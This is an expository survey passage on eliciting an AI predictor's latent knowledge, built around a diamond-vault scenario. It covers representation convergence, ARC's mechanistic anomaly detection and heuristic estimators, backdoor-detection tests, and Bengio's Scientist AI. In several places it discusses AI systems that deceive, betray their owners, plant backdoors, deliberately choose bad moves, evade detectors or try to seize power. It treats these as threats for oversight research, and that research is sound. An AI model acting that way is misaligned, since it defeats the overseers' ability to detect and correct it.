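Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that human and machine concepts do share enough structure to be matched. They hypothesize that networks trained for different purposes on different kinds of data are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. The hypothesis is named after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what we perceive.

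Their main test used images from Wikipedia and the captions that go with them. A vision model turns each image into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same for each caption. For each image, the researchers found the ten most similar images according to the vision model. They then found the ten captions most similar to its caption according to the language model, and counted how many of the pairs were the same:

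score = average over all items of (number of shared neighbours / 10)

A score of 1 means the two models pick identical neighbours. With 1,024 items, chance gives about 0.01. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference. In a separate test of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to each other.

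They suggest that fewer representations suit many tasks than suit a few, and that larger networks are better at finding the ones that do. They also prove convergence in an idealised world of discrete events. There, a network learns to tell whether two observations happened close together in time. In the best solution, the similarity of observations *a* and *b* is, up to a constant,

log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))]

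If two events happen together eight times as often as chance predicts, their similarity is log 8. When images and sentences each record every event without loss, the probabilities of events happening together are the same in both, and so are the similarities. In real data, colour similarities learned from how often colours occur together in images roughly match those learned from text, and both resemble how people perceive colours.

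The proof requires that different events always produce different observations. A camera that gives the same picture for a diamond and a fake breaks this requirement, so the proof does not cover the cases where the vault's owner needs help.

Critics have mostly questioned the measurements. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that larger networks can look more similar by chance. Some measures rise simply because a network represents each item with more numbers. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours networks with more layers. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that images no longer went with their captions, and measured how much similarity remained.

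Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of models. The correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, a measure that compares all the similarities at once, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which things they place close together, but not in how close they place them.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, conclude that image and text models share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. Among 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be almost any other car, and two models may agree on it only because nothing closer is available. Among millions, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same make for a language model. Expanding the search from 1,024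 to 15 million items reduced the agreement score for ten neighbours from 0.135 to 0.008, while scores for pairs of models trained on the same kind of data stayed stable.

In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies conflict largely because their tests differ in strictness. Two models that agree on every distance must agree on every neighbour, but the reverse doesn't hold. The ten nearest neighbours among 15 million items are also much closer than the ten nearest among 1,024, so at least part of the fall in agreement comes from comparing items at shorter range.

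Shi and colleagues also found that the correction for chance alone can remove a trend when it is applied to the best match over all layers. For the LLaMA-1 language models, it changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. The trend kept its direction when they prepared the data as the original study did and compared middle layers or last layers instead. So it is still unclear whether distances converge.

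*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) distinguishes the relations between items from the distances between them, and finds that models agree on the relations across the whole dataset as well as among neighbours. Its evidence for the wider agreement comes from comparing, across models, the set of links that joins all the items with the least total length. Shi and colleagues calculated that about 88% of the links two models share join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the evidence from neighbours.

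Most of this research concerns still images and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) studies networks that forecast how a scene will change after an action, an area it describes as largely unexplored. These networks are much closer to the vault's predictor. Huh and colleagues expect less convergence among systems built for one narrow purpose. They also note that developers often try to build systems that resemble people, so some of the similarity may reflect the developers' aims.

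Two other papers object to the philosophical reading of the results. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks come to resemble one another, but denies that they could be converging to a "statistical model of reality", because that isn't a representation. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), we also need an account of what determines a representation's content, or we risk mistaking a spurious correlation for a real one. The second objection seems to me more important for a reporter, because two predictors trained on the same footage could agree perfectly by both tracking what is on the screen.

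 Agreement between them would then say nothing about diamonds.

The owner also needs human and machine concepts to match more finely than anyone has measured. A shared category of glittering stones would not help, because it would include the fake diamond too.

### Reducing one theory to another

In May 2026 a contributor to the forum LessWrong asked, in *can elk be brute forced intertheoretic reduction*, whether someone with unlimited computing power could find the dictionary by proof instead of training. Physicists already prove that newer theories reduce to older ones. In special relativity, for example, an object's momentum is mv/√(1 − v²/c²), where *m* is its mass, *v* its speed and *c* the speed of light. At 300 kilometres per second, this differs from Newton's *mv* by about one part in two million. The derivation also serves as a small dictionary, showing which quantity in the newer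 theory corresponds to Newton's mass.

The proposal is to write down the human model of physics formally, prove that the predictor's model reduces to it under normal conditions, and read the dictionary off the proof. The contributor assumes that the predictor only tries to predict, and that something closely correlated with the real diamond matters to its forecasts. The main reason for hope is that there should be only one proper way to match two models of physics. If there were several equally good ways, the contributor argues, human physics wouldn't be grounded in anything.

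That last step needs more argument, because several mappings can preserve the truth of every sentence, as Putnam's swaps do. A proof would therefore need a rule about which mappings count as reductions, and the contributor concedes that philosophers haven't fully defined reduction. If the rule allows too many mappings, Sutter and colleagues' theorem on causal abstraction suggests that almost any account of the predictor will pass. Natural latents offer part of a rule. A concept that is natural over two parts of the world carries over to any later theory that makes the same predictions about those parts and explains the connection between them.

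The proposal has an advantage over training on labels. A good fake screen fools the labeller but obeys ordinary physics, so a mapping proved for the matter and light in an untampered room would still hold behind the screen, as long as the predictor uses the same reasoning for the untampered room and the space behind the screen.

The contributor worries that the predictor might mix high-level and low-level variables, use several models of physics at once, or rely on rules of thumb instead of laws, in which case there might be no theory to reduce. The owner would also have to define the words in the question in terms of physics, which is manageable for "diamond" but much harder for "robber". Christiano and colleagues set aside a similar idea, in which AI assistants improve human understanding, because it might take too much computation. The contributor replies that nobody has a solution that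 takes a lot of computation either.

### A solar system and an atom

The author who restated the problem in logical terms argues that structure alone can't show what a model is a model of. The example was the unlabelled solar system that could pass for an atom. In the old picture of the atom, electrons circle a nucleus as planets circle the sun, and the pull on them follows the same rule:

force = constant × a × b / r²

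Here *r* is the distance between two bodies, and *a* and *b* are their masses in one case and the sizes of their electric charges in the other, but you can't tell which from the equation.

More detail breaks this tie, because planets attract one another and electrons repel one another. Exact ties are rare, so near ties are the more practical worry. Suppose people judge a diamond and a glass replica to be 1 unit apart, and each to be 4 units from the pedestal. The predictor has three unlabelled states with the same distances between them. We can tell which state is the pedestal, but not which of the other two is the diamond. If the diamond were 4.2 units from the pedestal and the replica 4.0, we could tell them apart, but an error of a few tenths could reverse the answer. It would be rash to rely on differences that small when there are doubts about whether networks agree on distances at all.

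Matching by structure has worked on easier problems. Koepke and colleagues mention 2025 experiments in which Schnaus and colleagues matched images to words without any paired examples. The datasets had only 100 categories, and Koepke and colleagues say that such results do not scale to realistic data.

One reply to the objection is that the predictor is partly labelled, because people can see what its footage shows. Alice's and Bob's natural latents similarly depend on observations they share. Such observations would be enough to tell planets from electrons, but not a diamond from a perfect replica, which looks the same on camera. To tell those two apart, the owner would have to look elsewhere, for instance at what the predictor forecasts if a jeweller tests the stone.

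### Following a concept from its first appearance

As a remedy, the author proposes that the reporter trace each concept from its first appearance in training, much as causal theories trace a name back to the occasion of naming. The author thinks the way a name was introduced can also affect its meaning. "The Evening Star is the Morning Star" is informative while "Venus is Venus" isn't, arguably because people introduced the first two names in different circumstances. Similarly, two states with the same structure might be easy to tell apart if one appeared while the predictor was training on planets and the other while it was training on atoms.

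Following a concept requires a way to recognise it as the network changes. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) tried to do this across checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They used a *crosscoder*, which learns a single list of features for several checkpoints, with separate weights for reading and rebuilding each checkpoint's activity. Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint would produce separate lists of features, with no way to compare them.

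They then estimated how much switching off each feature would weaken the model's preference for the correct form of a verb, as in "the dogs bark" rather than "the dogs barks". A feature's share at one checkpoint is the size of its effect there divided by the sum of its effect sizes at all the checkpoints. The table gives the shares for four features of Pythia, a language model with 1 billion parameters, after training on 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

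| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The word fragment "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Crosscoders let researchers see roughly when a feature starts to matter during training and when it fades. Very early checkpoints are often hard to analyse this way, but Bayazit and colleagues found that their crosscoders rebuilt the activity of partly trained models with little loss. This gives some support to the author's plan to start early.

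Other results make the plan look harder. The feature for "man" almost stopped affecting the task and then became important again, so a reporter that tracked it by its effects would have lost it for a while. The researchers also found that features for particular word fragments or languages gradually gave way to more general ones. A label that was right early in training could therefore become too narrow, and someone would have to decide whether the later feature represented the same concept. In another model, OLMo, the internal activity kept changing long after accuracy levelled off.

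These experiments also concern grammar, where people know the right answers, and people named the features by looking at the text that activated them most strongly. A state named "diamond" in this way could represent either the diamond or its picture, since the two appear together in ordinary footage. Developers who control the order of training could do better by introducing staged thefts early, with the picture still in place after the diamond is gone, and checking whether one state splits into two. But they could stage only the kinds of tampering they understand, so they would still need a reason to think the labelled state kept its meaning when the predictor encountered other kinds.

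## Checking whether a prediction holds for the usual reason

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center turned to an approach that doesn't require the owner to know what any internal state means. Christiano, who developed the approach with Mark Xu, describes it in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). The owner collects scenes in which the diamond certainly stayed in the vault, then finds an explanation of why the predictor forecasts that the camera will show a diamond in those scenes. For each new plan, the owner checks whether the same explanation accounts for the forecast.

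*Mechanistic anomaly detection* looks for unusual processing, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. A mechanistic anomaly occurs when a predictor reaches an ordinary forecast about an ordinary scene in a new way, but not when it handles a strange scene in its normal way.

### The real diamond and the fake

In a forecast that the diamond will stay in place, millions of pixels form a very specific pattern. The views from different cameras agree, and the diamond keeps its shape and position for an hour. Christiano wants to explain this forecast in terms of the predictor's weights and inputs, because a finished network's behaviour depends only on them. Saying that training made the predictor match reality does not give that kind of explanation.

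Suppose the predictor simulates light and atoms. In the trusted scenes, the diamond's atoms form a stable arrangement, so light reflects off them the same way from one frame to the next, which is why the forecast image doesn't change.

Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The arrangement of atoms changes, and the forecast image stays the same only because the robber designed the fake to reflect light as the diamond did. If the robber tampers with the camera instead, the usual explanation fails because the camera no longer receives light from the pedestal.

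Even an atom-for-atom replica fails the check. Atoms normally stay in place because the forces between them resist small disturbances, but here a huge disturbance happened to leave the same arrangement. Christiano suggests that we could simply define an action as "not stealing the diamond" if it leaves the diamond on camera for the normal reason.

The trusted scenes can replace a dictionary only if the explanation is detailed enough. "The predictor expects the camera to show what it showed before" is too general, because it applies equally well to the diamond and the fake.

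### Explanations as estimates that can change

The explanation ARC has in mind is a *heuristic argument*, a calculation that estimates some quantity from a network's structure and can be revised in light of further considerations. A person doesn't have to be able to follow it. Nobody expects to prove that a large network's forecasts are consistent with object permanence, but a good estimate may still be possible. Introducing an interview with Xu, Filan (2023) explains the hope that a mathematical account of such reasoning would also define a mechanistic anomaly.

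The basic method is to presume two things are independent until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. Suppose a predictor forecasts that the camera will show a diamond in 50% of scenes and that a pressure plate under the pedestal will register the diamond's weight in 50%. If the two are independent, both happen in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of scenes.

Someone then notices that both forecasts depend on one internal variable, which is on in half the scenes. When it is on, each sensor has a 96% chance of giving the reading for a diamond, and when it is off, a 4% chance. The correction is the covariance, which measures how much the shared variable makes the two readings go together:

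variance of the shared variable × its effect on the camera × its effect on the plate = 0.25 × 0.92 × 0.92 ≈ 0.21

The new estimate is 0.25 + 0.21 = 0.46, or 46%. The explanation of why the sensors agree now includes the shared variable, although nobody has had to say what that variable stands for. A later discovery, such as a power fault that affects both sensors, could change the estimate again.

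Estimates of this kind differ from testing a network on many examples. Michael Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates the difference in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). Winer asks what the average score would be if each whole number up to 2³⁰ scored +1 for having an even number of prime factors and −1 for having an odd number.

Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1, for a total of 40. Someone who treats them as a representative sample estimates the average as 40/1,000 = 0.04. A heuristic estimator starts by assuming that both scores are equally common and that one number's score gives no information about another's. The unchecked numbers therefore add zero to its estimate of the total, and it estimates the average as 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

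Winer admits that such an estimate could be badly wrong if the presumption is false. ARC claims that some further argument would then explain the error, and that the estimator could use this argument as "advice". ARC wants to avoid assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, since a deceptive system would behave well in every test.

### Deciding whether an explanation covers a new case

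A real explanation would have many parts, and some might involve tampering even if no trusted scene contained any, because the predictor may always give tampering a small probability. Christiano's test therefore considers *sub-explanations*, which keep only some of the parts. The owner picks a number ε that is larger than the total share of bad reasons in the trusted scenes. A sub-explanation is "plausibly good" if it still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the forecasts that the diamond will look safe. If any plausibly good sub-explanation fails to account for a new forecast, the owner rejects the plan.

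Suppose three mechanisms account for 60%, 39.9% and 0.1% of these forecasts, and ε is 0.2%. The owner doesn't know which mechanism is tampering. A sub-explanation can leave out the smallest mechanism and still account for 99.9% of the forecasts, but it can't leave out either of the others. A plan that looks good because of the smallest mechanism therefore fails the test, while one that looks good because of either of the others passes.

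The parts have to be general mechanisms, because if a part could be an arbitrary list of scenes, you could always leave out the scene in question, and the test would reject everything. Innocent mechanisms can also be rare. If a billion equally common mechanisms make diamonds look stable and ε is one in a billion, the owner can't tell any one of them from tampering. Christiano considers this problem manageable, because the owner can make ε smaller or ask for plans that rely on the usual mix of mechanisms.

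A more serious problem is that good plans may work for new reasons. If nobody tried to rob the vault in the trusted scenes, a clever defence against a robber is as unfamiliar as tampering, so the test may reject both. Christiano suggests using the camera and the pressure plate together. After a successful defence, both sensors give the right reading because the diamond is still there, whereas if a robber tampers with both, their readings agree without that usual common cause.

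So Christiano also requires a sub-explanation to account for each sensor's reading in the new case separately. When the diamond is defended, the sub-explanation must then include the defence's effect on the diamond, and the usual link from the diamond to both sensors explains why they agree. When the robber tampers with the sensors, the sub-explanation can include the robber's effect on each sensor but leave out the robber's contribution to their agreement. The agreement is then unexplained, so the owner rejects the plan. Christiano thought this approach plausible for simple kinds of explanation but had mostly put it aside until ARC understood explanations better.

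In the comments on Christiano's post, Vaniver objected that important tasks usually require something new. No trusted example shows an AI-designed drug curing an incurable cancer, so there is no usual reason for the cure. Christiano answered that the patient should *appear* healthy on camera for the usual reason, but need not *be* healthy for the usual reason. This is a good answer when a familiar outcome, such as good health, lies between the new method and the sensors, but it helps less when nobody has seen the outcome before.

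### The steps that must succeed

For its plan, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) needs a formal definition of an explanation, a way to find explanations of important behaviour, and a way to decide whether a particular case of that behaviour is due to a given explanation. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC considered finding explanations the main technical risk because it had no simple argument that this should be possible.

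An explanation can be larger than the model it explains. The rules of the Game of Life take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but explaining a correlation between distant cells might require describing a pattern of 250 cells. One hope was that explanations would be smaller, which would let a computer search for a model and its explanation at once, updating the explanation a little whenever training changed the model.

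*Finding gliders in the game of life*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), works through an example of finding a hidden structure by looking for the reason behind a correlation. The structures are gliders, small patterns that travel diagonally across the game's grid. Gliders can cause a noticeable correlation only if they often arise by chance, so a search that tries as many random arrangements as the model simulates should find them too. The search therefore looks feasible in this case, but ARC had neither a general argument nor a clear counterexample.

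A related question is whether a computer can always tell two mechanisms apart once both exist. Christiano's example is a test for prime numbers. If *n* is prime, then *xⁿ* and *x* leave the same remainder when divided by *n*, for every whole number *x*. A few other numbers, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, also pass for every *x*, but by coincidence. A small change to the test distinguishes them from primes, though it could have turned out that no fast method did. Christiano knew of no clear case in which two distinct mechanisms produced the same result and no efficient method could tell them apart.

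If such cases exist, they are a problem for every approach to the vault, because even with perfect labels a reporter couldn't learn to tell a real diamond from a fake. ARC also considers the objection that its plan merely moves the whole difficulty into "finding explanations". It replies that finding explanations becomes a well-posed search once they are formally defined, whereas alignment usually begins with goals that nobody can define. That would be real progress, but ARC doesn't yet have the formal definition.

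*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is a 2025 series of posts by someone who worked at ARC for a little over a year and became sceptical of the plan. It describes an obstacle that arises even when it is clear what counts as an anomaly. Suppose a slow, trusted system works out the right answer, and a fast system has learned to agree with it. An anomaly is then any case in which the fast system would disagree. But if the slow system plays chess by searching every possible continuation and the fast one is a neural network, the network may contain nothing that corresponds to the steps of the search. It is hard to see how anyone would explain why the two agree, or detect the network choosing a bad move on purpose.

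False alarms are another obstacle. The author expected them whenever a robber brought a slightly different kind of drill, while others at ARC expected them only in much stranger situations. Without a working algorithm, they could not settle the disagreement.

ARC also suggested separating tampering from honest defence by deleting half the steps of a plan and checking whether the cameras still agree. An honest defence with half its steps missing may let the thief take the diamond, but all the cameras will then show an empty pedestal. Half-finished tampering may leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing none. However, an honest system may also have to protect the cameras from a robber's tampering. Deleting half of its steps would then produce the same contradiction, and the owner would reject a good plan, a problem for which ARC had no solution.

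### Whether the method could fail

In the comments on the 2022 post, Ramana Kumar objected that the approach is unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a predictor that forecasts a safe-looking diamond, knows that the diamond isn't safe, and makes its forecast for the usual reason. But if the predictor knows about the theft, the usual explanation no longer applies. The method would then succeed by definition, because "knowing" about the theft would just mean having a different explanation.

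Christiano replied that we can look for cases where we would intuitively say that a model knows the difference between two mechanisms, even though no heuristic argument distinguishes them. We can also avoid the word "know" by asking whether training could produce a system that carries out a complicated plan to tamper with the sensors while every explanation of its normal behaviour still applies. If ARC succeeds in formalising explanations, researchers can test the method on networks with known hidden mechanisms.

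The reply shows that the approach makes a claim about the world, but not yet how to check that claim. Winer wrote in June 2026 that nobody had turned the hope into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, and that he couldn't begin to say how the method would work. So Kumar's objection still applies in practice, even if Christiano is right that it fails in principle.

Kumar also raised the problem of ontology mismatch. The predictor might have an alien concept that resembles object permanence in the trusted scenes but differs from ours elsewhere. Its forecast of a fake diamond could then follow from the same explanation as before. Christiano tentatively thought that this failure couldn't happen, even if the predictor's concepts were as strange as possible. He asked for a concrete description of what the robber does and of the circuit that treats it as normal. If Christiano is right, the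 owner can detect theft without translating the predictor's concepts.

Vikrant Varma suggested a case in which deception is part of the usual explanation. A system might decide in every scene whether to tell the truth or betray its owner, and always choose to tell the truth in training. Christiano answered that a sub-explanation could replace this decision with the fixed answer "tell the truth". It would account for all the trusted behaviour but not for a later lie, so the test would flag the lie. This works only if the system never lied in the trusted scenes. One worry in the 2025 posts is that a scheming system might already have misbehaved in small ways that nobody noticed.

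### Tests on networks

Christiano proposed several tests that researchers can run before they have a theory of explanations. In one, an attacker plants a *backdoor* in a network by training it to behave normally except when its input contains a hidden trigger. A defender sees each input and has to say whether the trigger caused the output. The test is harder if the defender must choose a method before the attacker designs the backdoor.

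Other tests use mechanisms that occur naturally in language models. For example, a character in a story may answer a question wrongly because the model lacks the relevant knowledge or because it is portraying a character who lacks it. A detector given only examples of the first kind of mistake should flag the second.

EleutherAI, a research group, tried methods based on attribution patching, a quick way to estimate how much each internal activation affects the output. According to its *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, none of these methods consistently did better than detectors that only checked whether the activations looked unusual. Detectors did better when applied to whole batches of cases. Batch detection could reveal a problem in a group of plans, but the vault's owner has to decide about one plan at a time.

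The researchers also found it fairly easy to detect images altered to fool a classifier, but they didn't test whether an attacker who knew about the detector could evade it. A planner that searches for plans the detector accepts would be such an attacker.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) used quirky models like the ones that make mistakes for Bob. They trained detectors to use the models' internal features to flag cases that differed substantially from the training environment, so that a supervisor could investigate or discard them. The detectors separated normal from anomalous cases very well on some tasks, but none worked for all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues concluded that the methods might be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses would probably need better detectors and better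 ways to evaluate them.

These experiments show that flagging unusual internal activity is an unreliable substitute for ARC's own method. They don't test that method itself, because the detectors don't use heuristic arguments.

### ARC's plan from 2025

In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal, which *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) describes as outperforming random sampling. The paper starts with a "catastrophe detector", which might be a group of AI systems that carefully investigates each output of a model. Developers would search for inputs that lead to catastrophic outputs and train the model to avoid those outputs. A rare catastrophe may never appear among the cases anyone tries, so ARC wants to estimate its probability from the network's weights.

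This could work even if the detector were far too slow to run on every output. But it assumes the detector can recognise a catastrophe, and in the original vault problem the evidence may look fine.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has met its goal for one simple class of networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm that estimates the average output of networks with random weights without running them on any input. The algorithm starts from the distribution of the inputs and approximates how each layer changes it, including the most important correlations. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was sometimes as accurate as sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, although it often took longer to run.

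The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. Taking 10,000 samples gives almost no information about an output that occurs once in a million cases. Using a similar amount of arithmetic, ARC's algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities that small to within 30%.

Training creates structure that the algorithm doesn't track, so these results don't yet extend to trained networks. ARC hopes to record each new piece of structure as training adds it and pass it to the estimator as advice. Most cryptographers believe a finished program can be scrambled so thoroughly that studying its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs, so ARC may need to watch the whole of training. Winer says ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice. He lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan, mostly set aside for now.

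Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) describes ARC's plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, including the behaviour of large neural networks, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, and he gives this less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. If the plan fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

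He considers the work worthwhile because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) likewise presents ARC's work as a backup plan. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, November 2026), Christiano thought no single current approach had a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence.

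Mechanistic anomaly detection now appears only in a footnote to Christiano's plan. He still believes explanations will let developers reward a system according to the *causes* of what people observe, but ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently because finding explanations at all is probably the bottleneck. ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard.

Until then, he would ask an estimator about observations. It would never report that a system was trying to seize power, but it could estimate the chance that an investigation would find something horribly wrong, and the estimate should rise sharply when the system made its attempt. The vault's owner could similarly ask how likely a jeweller would be to find a fake, without sending for a jeweller. But if a thief left a replica that no examination could expose, the estimate would stay low. Christiano acknowledges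 this gap and says that closing it would require a way to refer to the causes of our observations, which the 2022 proposal was meant to provide.

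## Training a predictor to keep facts apart from assertions

Christiano still lacks a way to refer to the causes of our observations. Yoshua Bengio and co-authors want to build one into the predictor from the start. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they propose a "Scientist AI" that would estimate how likely statements are to be true but have no goals of its own. Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop it. The Scientist AI's variables would be sentences in human language, so the vault's owner could ask it about the diamond without a separate reporter.

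### Theories and probabilities

The Scientist AI has two parts. A *world model* generates theories that would explain the data, each made up of statements about what causes what. An *inference machine* takes a question and gives the probability of an answer, averaged over the theories according to their weights:

weight of a theory ∝ its prior probability × the probability of the data if the theory is true

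A theory's prior probability halves with every extra bit needed to write it down, so a theory ten bits longer than another starts out 1,024 times less likely. The two parts are separate because a theory can be far shorter than the calculations it requires. For example, the rules of Go fit on one page, but playing Go well takes a large network.

According to the Scientist AI proposal, an AI poses the kind of danger at issue only if it has knowledge, ways to act on the world and goals. The Scientist AI would have knowledge, but it could only output probabilities. Its training would reward it for explaining a fixed set of data and never for what happens after someone reads its answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then plays badly to make sure it does.

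Language models also produce probabilities, but of words. If the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" appears in the training text, a language model learns that people write such things. Telling the model to make only true statements doesn't fix this, because it learned from the writing of people who sometimes lie or make mistakes even when told to state truths.

The Scientist AI would record the observation "someone wrote that X", which is true whether or not X is. It would treat X itself as a latent variable that may help explain why someone wrote it. The writer's intentions may be another cause, and the system would have to discover such causes for itself. "Is X true?" and "Would someone say X?" are questions about different variables. Under this proposal, a question about X should therefore get the system's own estimate instead of a forecast of what people would say.

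### Two witnesses and a third person

An example with invented numbers shows how far apart the two answers can be. Let X be "the diamond is in the vault". An alarm has gone off, and after past alarms the diamond was still there only 20% of the time. A guard and a visitor, who haven't spoken to each other, both assert X. The guard says this in 90% of cases when it is true and 10% when it is false. For the visitor, the figures are 60% and 40%. By Bayes' rule:

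P(X | both assert X) = (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.108 / 0.140 ≈ 0.77

A third person sees only the camera feed, and thieves usually leave a good fake. This person asserts X in 95% of cases when it is true and 90% when it is false, so:

P(third person asserts X) = 0.77 × 0.95 + 0.23 × 0.90 ≈ 0.94

Now suppose a scale under the pedestal registers no weight. This happens 2% of the time when the diamond is there, because of faults, and 98% of the time when it is gone. The third person doesn't know about the scale.

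| Evidence after the alarm | Probability of X | Probability that the third person asserts X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 91% |
| Guard and visitor assert X | 77% | 94% |
| Guard and visitor assert X, scale registers no weight | 6% | 90% |

A direct translator would answer from the middle column, and a human simulator from the last. The scale reading greatly changes the probability of X but hardly affects the forecast of what the third person will say.

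The system also needs information about where each assertion came from. If the visitor only repeated what the guard said, the second assertion would add nothing, and the probability of X before the scale reading would be 69% instead of 77%.

### Marking the training text

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turn the idea into formal requirements. Before training, a program would rewrite every source as one of two kinds of record. A *factual observation* is a direct measurement, the output of a computation that someone has run, or a proven statement. A *communication act* records who said what, where and when. Most ordinary text would become communication acts. For example, a claim on the Flat Earth Society's website that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards would become a record that the society said so in 2025.

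These records alone wouldn't train the predictor to judge claims that nobody has checked. The design therefore includes an *Explainer*, which suggests latent statements that might account for a record. If a record shows that someone asserted X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among its suggestions. The predictor gives this statement a probability and uses it to predict the record, and training adjusts the predictor according to how accurate the prediction is. This gives the predictor practice in judging X even on subjects where the data contain only assertions.

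Deciding what counts as a factual observation takes judgement. LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, though it is neither a direct measurement nor a proof. Bengio and colleagues would treat published scientific theories as communication acts, which the system may doubt, but they let designers mark some scientific statements as facts. In the vault, the program could record either "the camera registered these pixels" or "the diamond was on the pedestal". If it recorded the second as a fact and the labeller was wrong, the predictor would have to accept the mistake as true. Recording only the pixels avoids this but leaves the diamond's location unrecorded.

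The case for the design rests mainly on argument. The 2026 paper sets out what the marking must achieve but doesn't provide a finished algorithm for it or test whether current training methods meet its requirements. LawZero says the assumptions behind the proposal "would benefit from empirical stress-testing". According to the 2025 proposal, researchers had tried its methods of inference only on short theories about particular subjects.

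An independent experiment gives some support to the idea that predicting text can lead a model to represent truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes an artificial world in which every subject has one correct attribute. Each training text gives attributes for two subjects. In a small share of texts, random errors replace the correct attributes, and an error in the first half makes one in the second half more likely. A language model can therefore predict the second attribute better if it infers whether the text is truthful. Models trained in this world separated true from false statements much as large language models do. But the errors were random, whereas a good fake leads people to make the same mistake, which is much harder to distinguish from the truth.

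### What ties a sentence to its fact

The two-witness calculation assumed that X meant the diamond was in the vault. A system that has only the witnesses' reports, and has to work out both what X means and how reliable the witnesses are, could instead take X to mean that the diamond is gone. It would then put the chance of X after an alarm at 80%, and conclude that the guard asserts X 10% of the time when X is true and 90% of the time when it is false. Every combination of reports would be as probable as before, but after both witnesses asserted X, the system would give X a probability of 23% instead of 77%.

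Assuming that people usually say true things would rule out this reversal. Bengio and colleagues rely on a broader argument about compression. The same words appear in the record "the guard said that the diamond is in the vault" and in the latent statement "the diamond is in the vault", so the shortest theory will give them the same meaning in both. That meaning also has to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions, measurements and other people's assertions. A theory that gave the words a deviant meaning would have to be longer, so the prior would give it a lower probability.

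This seems like a good argument against a reversed or scrambled dictionary, but a weaker one against the human simulator. Two theories could both include the diamond's location, what viewers of the footage would conclude, and how fakes mislead them, and differ only in which variable is named "the diamond is in the vault". They would predict the same records and could be about equally long, so compression gives little reason to prefer either.

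Bengio and colleagues expect factual variables to dominate because one fact can explain many assertions, whereas a theory that treats assertions as basic must explain each one separately. But a widely shared belief can also explain many assertions, and it causes them more directly than the fact does.

The factual observations could determine which variable gets the name. On subjects with plenty of measurements, the predictor would learn that an unattributed sentence matches the measurements even when people dispute them. It might then treat such sentences the same way on subjects without measurements. Bengio and colleagues present this as an assumption to test. They suggest checking whether the predictor treats "X" differently from "someone said X", whether its answers stay the same under translation and rewording, and whether they are logically consistent, including on subjects that appear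 mostly as assertions.

A predictor that reported popular opinion could pass many of these tests. To catch it, the researchers could remove every record that directly refutes a common misconception, leave enough measurements to infer the truth, and then ask the predictor about it.

If the meaning remains unclear, Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to be uncertain. Suppose that, after the scale reading, it gives equal weight to two interpretations of X, one about the diamond and one about what the third person would say. Its answer would be the average of the probabilities under each interpretation, 6% and 90%, which is 48%. An owner who required 95% confidence would reject the plan. This protects the diamond as long as the predictor hasn't confidently ruled out the intended interpretation, which the paper also assumes.

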